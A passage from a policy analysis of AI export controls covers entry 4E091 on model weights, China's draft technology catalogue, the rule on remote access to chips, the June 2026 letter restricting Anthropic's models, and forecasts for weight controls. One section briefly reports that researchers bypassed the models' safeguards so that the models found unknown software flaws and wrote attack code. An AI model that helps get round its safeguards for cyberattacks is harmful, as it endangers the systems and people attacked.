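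The opposite error was also possible. If an open developer published a very strong model along with an efficient way to train it, anyone might be able to match it with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold would stay at 10²⁶, and a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations would remain controlled even if it performed worse than the open one.

### Other objections

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would have undermined relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (quoted by Kharon, a company that sells data for screening trading partners). The rule was harsher on weights than on chips for these countries, which could expect approval for chips up to a quota but refusal for any weights above the limit.

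A fixed limit also becomes stricter as the industry grows, as the old computer limits did. BIS wrote that leading developers were scaling up their largest models severalfold each year. At a threefold annual increase, a company whose largest model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train would reach the limit in about 18 months. Unless open-weight models raised the limit, the entry would soon have covered many companies' ordinary products as well as the most advanced models.

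The rule's security conditions against theft applied to weights stored abroad. They did not cover weights stored in the United States, where a spy could also steal them and where American developers were most likely to keep the originals. Export law could not easily fill this gap.

### How the entry ended

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS head Jeffery Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. So 4E091 never took practical effect.

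The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to judge their own legal risk. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to determine whether the press release announcing this decision was itself a rule. If it is, the agency has to submit it to Congress, which can vote to overturn it.

*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a Chemical Facility Security News blog post, reports that the bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it in March. That rule would have removed parts of the January 2025 rule. The formal repeal did not come until November 19, 2026, in the rule on remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions that the November rule deleted, while the worldwide foreign direct product rule for chips remained in force.

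The different outcomes for chips and weights suggest that the government had not abandoned export controls in general. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the November rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls, and did not mention weights in its announcement. Chip controls had been in force since 2022, and officials, companies and allied governments had already organized around them. No one had ever been required to apply for a license under 4E091, so deleting it caused no disruption.

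After the deletion, BIS can still restrict closed-weight models through catch-all controls and is-informed letters, such as the one to Anthropic in June 2026. That letter covered access to the models, which 4E091 did not.

### China's draft

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The draft would add 40 technologies in AI, biotechnology and solar power, banning exports of 14 and restricting 26. According to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), 23 of the 40 are related to AI.

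The journalist Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine *South Wind Window*, sets out the tests for large models. The draft would restrict the core technology of a model that meets any one of these:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The draft would also restrict models trained on China's "important data" and ban exports of those trained on its "core data", a more sensitive category.

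The second test can cover models that fall below the first test's limit. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word fragment. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each fragment, and trains on 30 trillion fragments. Its training takes 6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion operations, or 1.8 × 10²⁵. That is less than a fifth of the first limit, but the model would still be controlled because of its total number of parameters.

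The third test is the closest to the American moving line, but it follows the best models of any kind rather than the best open-weight one. It can also loosen or tighten by itself, since a model may drop out of the top ten when competitors overtake it. Which models it covers would depend heavily on whose ranking the ministries use, because rankings often differ.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the draft measures performance directly, whereas training compute indicates it only indirectly. One criterion covers planning technology that can break a job into 20 or more steps, with at least 80 percent accuracy in the breakdown and 90 percent success on the steps. A company can get very different success rates by choosing easier or harder tasks, so these thresholds mean little without an agreed test.

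### Published models and registration

The draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Rong explains how this applies to four leading Chinese models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. The exemption covers the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but would meet the third test because it ranks in the top ten. It is exempt because DeepSeek has published the full weights under a permissive license.

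The draft's remaining controls mainly cover the transfer of unpublished technology, such as selling it to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad or installing a closed model on servers overseas. A foreign takeover of the company that owns the technology also counts. The draft does not cover ordinary access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, even if the model behind the service is on the list, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

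The new list probably covers takeovers partly because of Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities investigated and, in April 2026, ordered the parties to undo the deal. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Rong describes the list as a way to settle in advance which technologies the government considers national assets.

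China started supervising exports before its list was final. Until the new catalogue takes effect, companies have to register before exporting the listed technologies. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics said that this applied immediately, even to exports already under way, but that in most cases control did not mean a ban. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, said that registration could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology sales.

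The registration duty seems to cover new open-weight releases too. On October 22 a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas. If open release requires registration, the exemption covers only models that are already public, and the government learns about new ones before they come out. Under the American entry, publishing weights was enough to remove them from control.

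So far registration has not been a serious obstacle, since the two companies finished it within six days of the announcement. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available for download while the draft was open for comment, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). But a government that asks companies to register can later require them to get permission, and by then it will know which models they plan to release.

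After the comment period, the ministries are to publish a final version. The table compares their draft with the American entry.

| | US entry 4E091 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In the regulations from January 2025 to November 2026, never enforced | Comments closed on November 15, 2026; registration already required |
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Other tests | None, but weaker closed models exempt | 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten |
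| Published weights | Exempt | Exempt if already public |
| Use over a network | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign takeovers | Not covered by the entry | Covered |

The commerce ministry called the revision routine, saying that the catalogue both adds and removes technologies and that the revision followed international practice. The draft uses the same figure of 10²⁶ as the American rule, which suggests that officials had studied it. They published the draft a month before the United States deleted the rule. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a think tank, saw the draft as a sign that the trade truce between the two countries was fragile, and warned that Washington might retaliate. If it did, the controls could become bargaining chips, as controls on rare earths and chip-design software did in 2025.

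### American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models

A US export control list cannot keep Chinese open-weight models out of the United States, because it covers only what leaves the country. In July 2026 the research firm Trivium China described Washington as moving to limit the spread of these models there. It also reported that China's commerce ministry had discussed export controls on them with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

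The American export rules would be a poor tool for keeping downloadable Chinese models out of American products. Under the foreign direct product rule for weights, the United States could have claimed authority over a closed Chinese model trained on Nvidia chips, but published weights were exempt, whoever made them. The government would need a different kind of rule, such as a ban on government purchases or a limit on what American cloud companies may host.

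The reasons BIS gave in 2025 for not controlling open-weight models also count against such a rule. American researchers and small companies could no longer use models that developers elsewhere were adopting as cheaper alternatives to American ones, and no American restriction could recall the copies already in circulation.

Supporters of a restriction can answer that BIS based its decision partly on open-weight models being weaker than closed ones, and that at least one open-weight model now ranks among the world's top ten. That is a good reason to reassess the risks, but a weaker reason to single out Chinese models, because anyone can misuse a powerful open-weight model wherever its developer is based. A case against Chinese models in particular needs other grounds, such as hidden flaws in the weights or American companies' dependence on a foreign supplier.

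## Does using a chip or a model through the cloud count as an export?

For most of the cloud's history, the US did not count cloud use as an export. BIS took the position in 2009 that a customer who uses a computer over a network has not received an export, and it has not formally withdrawn that position. In June 2026 the Commerce Department contradicted it by requiring a license for foreigners to use two AI models, then dropped the requirement within three weeks. In November BIS limited remote use without treating it as an export, through a rule, now in force, that restricts the supply of chips to data centers that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

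### The three opinions

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether export rules applied to renting out computing power over the internet. BIS replied in January 2009 that the service itself is outside the regulations because the provider sends the customer no equipment, software or technology. If the provider also sends software or manuals that are not publicly available, those count as exports. The provider does not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

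The opinion has an exception for weapons. Americans need a license for any service, including cloud services, that they know will directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Under the regulations, being aware of a high probability that a service will help in this way counts as knowing. But the company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running, and a provider in that position will rarely know enough to need a license.

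For clouds, BIS also gave up an existing restriction on remote use because it was impractical. One license exception for exporting computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines, even remotely. In a cloud, a job can run on many computers at once and nobody can tell which ones, so BIS decided that the restriction did not apply there.

The second opinion, in January 2011, dealt with deemed exports. BIS held that a cloud provider does not need a license merely because foreign IT administrators maintain the systems on which customers keep controlled data. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a law firm, noted that the regulations did not directly discuss cloud computing, so companies had only these letters for guidance.

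The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned programs that customers run on the provider's server without downloading them. A company asked whether certain foreign governments could use strong encryption software this way, although they would need a license to obtain a copy. BIS answered that they could, because no software leaves the server. The user sends in data and gets processed data back. BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context", a remark that has become more important with AI models.

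The result seemed odd even then. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreigner who runs Adobe Photoshop on an American server and uses it exactly as if it were installed on a home computer. Villasenor (2016), in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, explains that export control is mainly about movement, whereas security and privacy are about access. That difference hardly matters for photo-editing software.

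### Renting chips that China could not buy

It began to matter in October 2022, when the United States restricted AI chips. A Chinese company could no longer import Nvidia H100s without a license, but it could rent remote access to them in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, because of the opinions, US controls did not stop data centers from selling this access to customers in countries that could not get the chips.

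Renting a chip gives a customer nearly everything that owning it would. A company can train a model on rented chips, download the weights and keep the model after the rental ends. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, the data center company in Singapore with the large Nvidia deals, sold Chinese companies this kind of access.

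The Commerce Department's first step, in January 2024, was to propose that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency powers and two executive orders, one of which President Trump revoked a year later. It covered only American providers and their foreign resellers, so it would have missed an Asian company that rented out its own chips.

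Rentals also continued after the AI Diffusion Rule's warning to cloud providers in January 2025. The warning was about customers who might export the weights they trained, and renting the chips remained legal.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would amend the 2018 export control act to let BIS regulate remote access to any controlled item. The House passed a version in September 2024, but the Senate did not. A new version was still pending on June 30, 2026, according to Mayer Brown, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

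### The limit of 12,000,000 TPP

The November 2026 rule restricts remote use without calling it an export. It added section 744.24, which covers shipments of advanced chips, or computers containing them, to data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, the shipper needs a license if it knows that the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

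Legally, the export is the shipment of the chip, and the Chinese customer's remote use is the end use. The catch-all controls of 1990 worked the same way, so BIS did not have to reverse its 2009 opinion.

An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

That is a small amount of computing power for training a leading model. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations per second at 16 bits. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 15 days, and a run of 10²⁶, the limit in the deleted entry for model weights, would take more than four years. Both would take longer in practice because training never reaches a chip's peak speed. Chinese companies can still rent enough to serve many users or train modest models. This fits BIS's stated aim in the rule, quoted by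 Johnson, of hindering the training of advanced models.

The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Otherwise, an operator could stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Suppose a Finnish operator rents out 500 H200s to Chinese companies at each of two sites. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million, and anyone who knows of the arrangement needs a license to ship advanced chips to either site.

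The license requirement seems to cover every advanced chip going to such a data center, including those meant for other customers. If the operator had 20,000 H200s and rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, every new advanced chip going there would need a license. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they sell to these customers from the rest.

The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If an operator bought them for European customers and later wants to rent them above the limit to a Chinese company, it needs a license for the change of use, even if it was not a party to the original export. US rules usually don't cover foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this control covers them however small the share. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products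 to show each user.

Some data centers were already selling this much computing power to Chinese companies when the rule came out. They have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests BIS's leverage over chips already installed abroad comes mainly from the operator's need to buy more. That could be enough, because AI chips go out of date quickly.

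In the rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of past deals in which companies from these countries used data centers remotely. Morrison Foerster calls the claims "significant but contestable". If BIS treats those deals as violations, it will have to explain why operators should not have relied on opinions it had published and left on its website. An operator's position would be weaker if it knew a customer was connected to the Chinese military, because the opinions never protected knowing help with the weapons programs they mention. Other end-use rules might also apply to the chips.

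The rule appears to have at least one gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security described it as a measure against data centers in third countries, and a chip delivered to a data center in Virginia is never exported. The old opinions therefore still seem to apply to a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap because it would regulate the access itself.

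China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17, two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Eighteen days in June

The Commerce Department had already taken a far more direct approach to AI models. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had released its Mythos model to a select group of users, and then released Fable, which had the same underlying capabilities but more safeguards, to the general public. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

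On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic now needed a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic could not tell American and foreign users apart on short notice, so it shut down both models for everyone. In a statement that day, quoted by S&P Global (2026), the company said the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments", but through a process set by law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It said the letter did not meet that standard.

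The government was concerned that hostile users could get past the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. Another American company had told officials that researchers had bypassed the safeguards, and that the models could then find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* identifies the company as Amazon and reports that the administration complained Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously.

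On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to strike down the letter, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's legal powers.

Lutnick eased the restrictions on June 26, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to an approved list of organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place but reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

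On June 30 the government also lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, and Anthropic restored it worldwide. According to Bove, both models were again available to their intended users, though in July S&P Global described the change as a partial reversal. Anthropic promised to give federal agencies its most advanced models for testing before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a safeguard failure is.

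Critics thought the episode had done lasting damage. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that it led foreign governments and businesses to treat dependence on American AI as a risk and pushed them toward open-weight models, many of them Chinese. They note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders.

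Z.ai must have built the model long before the letter, so the letter affected at most its timing and advertising. The paper also cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026, but most of that rise must also have come before June. The paper's point about staff is stronger. It reports that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and the letter barred Anthropic's non-citizens, other than permanent residents, from the models they had helped to build.

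### The legal bases for the letter

Lutnick cited two powers. The 2018 act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation also lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a license because of the risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia.

Neither legal basis fits the letter well. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to attack computer systems gives some factual support for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation applies to particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a license for every foreigner in the world. The power over emerging technologies is not limited to particular countries. It lets the department control exports of a technology, but it does not settle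 whether answering a user's question is an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises a possible defense for Anthropic, that the regulations exempt software already widely available to the public. This defense seems weak to me given how the product works. Millions of people may have used Fable 5, but Anthropic had not given any of them a copy.

### Is access a release?

The letter covered foreigners both abroad and inside the United States, and the law differs for each group. Giving users abroad access to the model would be an export if Anthropic sent the model out of the country. By the reasoning of the 2014 opinion, Anthropic did not, because the model stayed on its servers. Giving foreigners inside the United States access would be a deemed export if Anthropic "released" technology or source code to them.

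When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access does not count. The Harvard Law Review essay applies this to Fable 5, whose users get answers to their questions but never see the weights, architecture or source code. The essay accepts that the letter's theory probably holds for an Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights.

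Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to respond in the same way. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have done this with its models. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities abroad, giving foreign developers access to the model begins to look like exporting it gradually.

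Distillation makes access riskier, but it does not transfer the model itself. If a laboratory collects 10 million answers of 1,000 word fragments each, it has 10 billion fragments, less than 0.1 percent of the 15 trillion a large model might train on. A small amount of well-chosen data can improve a model a great deal, but the laboratory still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it, and it ends up with different weights.

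The essay also compares chatbot answers with ordinary software. Programmers can partly reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet BIS does not count showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make showing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer one. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export, so the stronger point for them is that Anthropic sent no code.

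Distillation also requires a large number of questions, while the letter covered even a single question from anyone. A control on distillation would limit bulk use or make providers check who is behind suspicious accounts.

The essay also discusses a different theory, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary for developing a controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. It also fits BIS's remark in 2014 that technology might be exported even when software is not. But the theory would justify controls on particular answers, while the letter restricted whole models without naming any controlled item they would help to develop.

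The shutdown is evidence that access and export differ, because Anthropic could not have recalled weights it had sent to users. The table compares what a foreign customer keeps in each case.

| What the customer gets | What it keeps if the supplier cuts it off | US position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A chip | The chip | License required for about 50 countries and for companies based in embargoed countries |
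| Remote use of a chip | Anything it made, including a trained model | Not an export in itself, but shipping chips to the data center may need a license |
| A model's weights | The whole model | No list entry since November; catch-all controls and letters remain |
| Remote use of a model | The answers | Not an export under the published opinions, though Commerce called it one in June |

By this comparison, the case for controlling remote use is stronger for chips than for models, because a customer can use rented computing power to train a model and keep it after the rental ends. A single answer from a model can still do serious harm, for example by helping someone attack a hospital's network, and cutting off the user afterwards would not undo it. That is a reason to regulate what models may do for any user, but export law is a poor way to do so because it leaves American attackers free to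 use the same model.

### What remains of the power

The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 a week after Legion LegalTech sued, before any court had ruled on the letter. Federal courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left for them to order, although they can continue if the government seems likely to repeat what it did. The legality of encryption controls was also left unsettled in 2003, when the judge dismissed Bernstein's second challenge without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional.

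In July, Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, S&P Global reports. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, assesses advanced models for the government. He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House.

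Kessler also said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their approval. His answer is easier to accept for the regulation on military intelligence than for the other power Lutnick cited, the section of the 2018 act on emerging technologies, because that section sets up an interagency process for identifying those technologies.

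Asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The June executive order is voluntary, but a developer that ignores it might receive a letter. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request, though there was no public sign of a letter. Axios reports that the company called such reviews unsustainable.

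The government has other legal routes, though none is clearly better. The Treasury Department already bans some cloud services to Russia under its sanctions powers, which cover transactions as well as exports. But the law behind those powers protects "informational materials", and a model's answers might qualify. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use the temporary 0Y521 entries to publish a control on models above a stated level of capability. Every developer would then know the threshold, but the control would not settle whether access is an export.

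Mayer Brown takes the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS does not yet have the authority it claimed in June. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since members of Congress sometimes propose a law just to remove doubt. BIS has meanwhile left its cloud opinions in place, and its website still listed those of 2009 and 2011 in August 2026, two months after the letter that contradicted them.

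The developers are best placed to challenge another letter, but they have reasons not to. Anthropic relies heavily on federal contracts, according to Bove, and was preparing to go public when the letter arrived. It disabled its models the same day and negotiated, while a customer filed the lawsuit.

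## Would controls on model weights expand, collapse or hold?

The United States has had no export control list entry for model weights since November 2026, so the forecasts below partly concern whether a new entry would last. A narrow control on closed weights could probably hold, because developers want to keep those weights secret anyway. A control on published weights would probably fail. The most likely expansion is in the use of export law to influence how American developers behave, which officials have already begun.

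### Three forecasts

People who expect controls to expand point to loopholes. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them, which BIS moved to limit in November 2026. The company could also obtain a model's weights, which BIS wrote 4E091 to prevent. If officials block both routes, it can distill the model, and if they stop that too, it can hire the engineers. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, argues that a model's outputs remain a security problem whatever a government does about weights. Leading models can probably produce technical information that needs a license under the munitions rules or the EAR, but both sets of rules are written for one known party sending fixed information to another.

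Those who expect collapse reply that a model is a file, which is harder to control than a chip. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, notes that chips are heavy and come from a few manufacturers, and compares controls on models to the encryption rules of the 1990s and the intrusion software proposal that BIS dropped. He adds that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although that model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in a British government test. However, GPT-5.5 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, and an Anthropic model succeeded more often. Omitting a rival's model is also as much a reason to broaden the control as to drop it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) goes further and urges policymakers to abandon export controls that miss their aims and have serious side effects.

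The forecast that controls will hold comes from the lawyer Joe Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, meaning stages of production or supply that a few companies dominate, as Nvidia and its manufacturers do for AI chips. If he is right, a control can last as long as officials apply it only at such a stage.

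### Copying and theft

A license requirement cannot physically stop someone from copying a model across a border. Cody says a model can cross in seconds, which is a slight exaggeration for the largest ones. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second would carry in about 13 minutes. It would also fit on a drive the size of a matchbox.

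This problem was worse for the makers of encryption software, because they wanted to sell copies to everyone. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret, which already prevents most of the transfers that an export control would block. A control would add little against thieves, who are already breaking the law and would not apply for a license. It would matter mainly for legal transfers, such as selling a model to a foreign company or installing a copy on a foreign customer's servers.

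*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that publication permanently removes that protection. A government that wanted to control open weights would have to act before release, and the developer would have to be within its reach.

### How long a lead lasts

Controlling closed weights would be pointless if open models offered the same abilities at the same time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long the leading open models trailed the first publicly available closed model with an equal score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

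Open models have been catching up at about this speed since at least 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models at its release that year, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Open models therefore supply what closed models supplied a few months earlier, so the forecast that controls will collapse is right about the direction but overstates the speed.

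The gap is wider for cyber tasks, the abilities that worried officials in June. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed the best open model for these tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the frontier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that a British government institute had estimated four to seven months in August. All these figures probably understate the lead a thief could gain, because laboratories may reach a given score privately before they release a model.

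A closed model's value falls quickly too. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 just 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and an earlier Kimi model can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion.

Export licensing is slow by comparison. More than half of the companies in the CSIS survey reported average waits of over 180 days. In that time, a model as good as the one awaiting a license might become available for anyone to download. The Wassenaar members take three years on average to agree on a control, and by then the model under discussion would no longer be in use.

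A delay of a few months can still be useful. Cody reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to find flaws in important software, had found more than 10,000 serious ones before the June shutdown. A delay gives defenders more time to fix them before attackers have a comparable model.

The collapse forecast also depends on someone continuing to publish strong models. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek do so now, but they could decide to sell access instead, and China's registration requirement gives Beijing a way to stop them. If they stopped, a control on closed weights would become more effective even if its text stayed the same.

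### The cost of 10²⁶ operations

An entry for weights needs a threshold, and both the United States and China chose 10²⁶ training operations. Suppose a chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half the peak speed of an H200 at 16 bits, and rents for $2 an hour:

- 10²⁶ operations ÷ 5 × 10¹⁴ a second = 2 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 56 million chip-hours.
- 56 million chip-hours × $2 = about $110 million.

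A cluster of 25,000 chips would finish the job in about three months. This calculation leaves out staff, experiments and failed runs, which can add a lot.

The price of a training run falls as chips improve. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites a forecast in which chip efficiency grows 1.65-fold a year. After three years, a chip would do about 4.5 times as much work, and if it still rented for $2 an hour, the same training run would cost about $25 million. The rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips gives $26 million. The newest chips may well rent for more than $2 an hour, in which case the price would fall more slowly.

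Lower costs bring in more developers. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from 12 developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. By the same calculation, 10²⁵ operations then cost about $11 million, so about as many developers could probably afford 10²⁶ within a few years. Only two of the 12, xAI and Anthropic, had a model that Epoch put above 10²⁶ at the time, and its estimate for Anthropic was speculative.

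### How many models would be covered

Nobody has a reliable current count of models above 10²⁶, because the leading developers rarely publish how much compute they used in training. Epoch's data from May 2026 add one more estimate, 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, but include none for most of the newest closed models. The true number is almost certainly well above three.

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above each threshold by projecting the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed developers would keep dividing their training compute between large and small models much as they had from 2017 to 2023. The table shows their forecast alongside one from Epoch AI.

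| Date | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2 | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2027 | About 30 (projected) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 81 (projected; 90% interval 45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2030 | Over 200 (projected) | Epoch AI |

An entry with a fixed threshold would therefore go from covering a couple of models to covering dozens without any decision by officials, much as the old computer limits became stricter when nobody raised them. BIS's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one might have slowed this growth. A threshold that moves with the largest training run would avoid most of the growth. Kumar and Manning expected 14 to 16 models to fall within a factor of ten of the largest run each year from 2025 to 2028. But such a threshold would free a model from controls because larger ones exist, even if it is still as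 dangerous as when officials first controlled it.

By Epoch's estimates, training compute tracks capability only loosely. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about 1/86 of the estimate for Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year after Grok 4 and scored about the same on Epoch's index. If BIS had enforced 4E091, Grok 4's weights would have needed a license in early 2026, even though anyone could download a comparable model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored slightly higher than both, and its estimated training compute, 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, is below the 4E091 limit.

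### Who would lobby

American software companies fought the encryption controls because they wanted to ship the controlled product. Hardly any leading developer wants to ship closed weights to foreign buyers, so a control-list entry limited to closed weights would face little domestic opposition. This supports the forecast that the controls would hold, but it also means that the entry would stop few planned transfers.

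Open weights have many more defenders. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions on Chinese developers of open models were possible. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare, an online journal of national security law. Nvidia has an interest because people who run open models need chips. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the organization behind the Firefox browser, reports that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

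Closed developers might gain from a ban on their cheapest competitors, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has never asked for one. According to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, he wants the government to control chips, prevent large-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. Limits on distillation would protect Anthropic's products as well as national security.

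Opponents of a ban disagree about what should replace it. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but says that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks. A Just Security article proposes judging open models one by one. It argues that export controls would force developers to check who was downloading their models, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. Another Just Security article warns that closing down American open models would leave the world to build on Chinese ones. That warning is harder to dismiss now that the best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one.

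### Are weights speech?

A developer who wanted to publish weights could also challenge a control in court. Appeals courts treated source code as speech in the Bernstein and Junger cases but did not decide whether compiled programs are speech. Weights are closer to compiled programs, since people cannot read them as they read source code.

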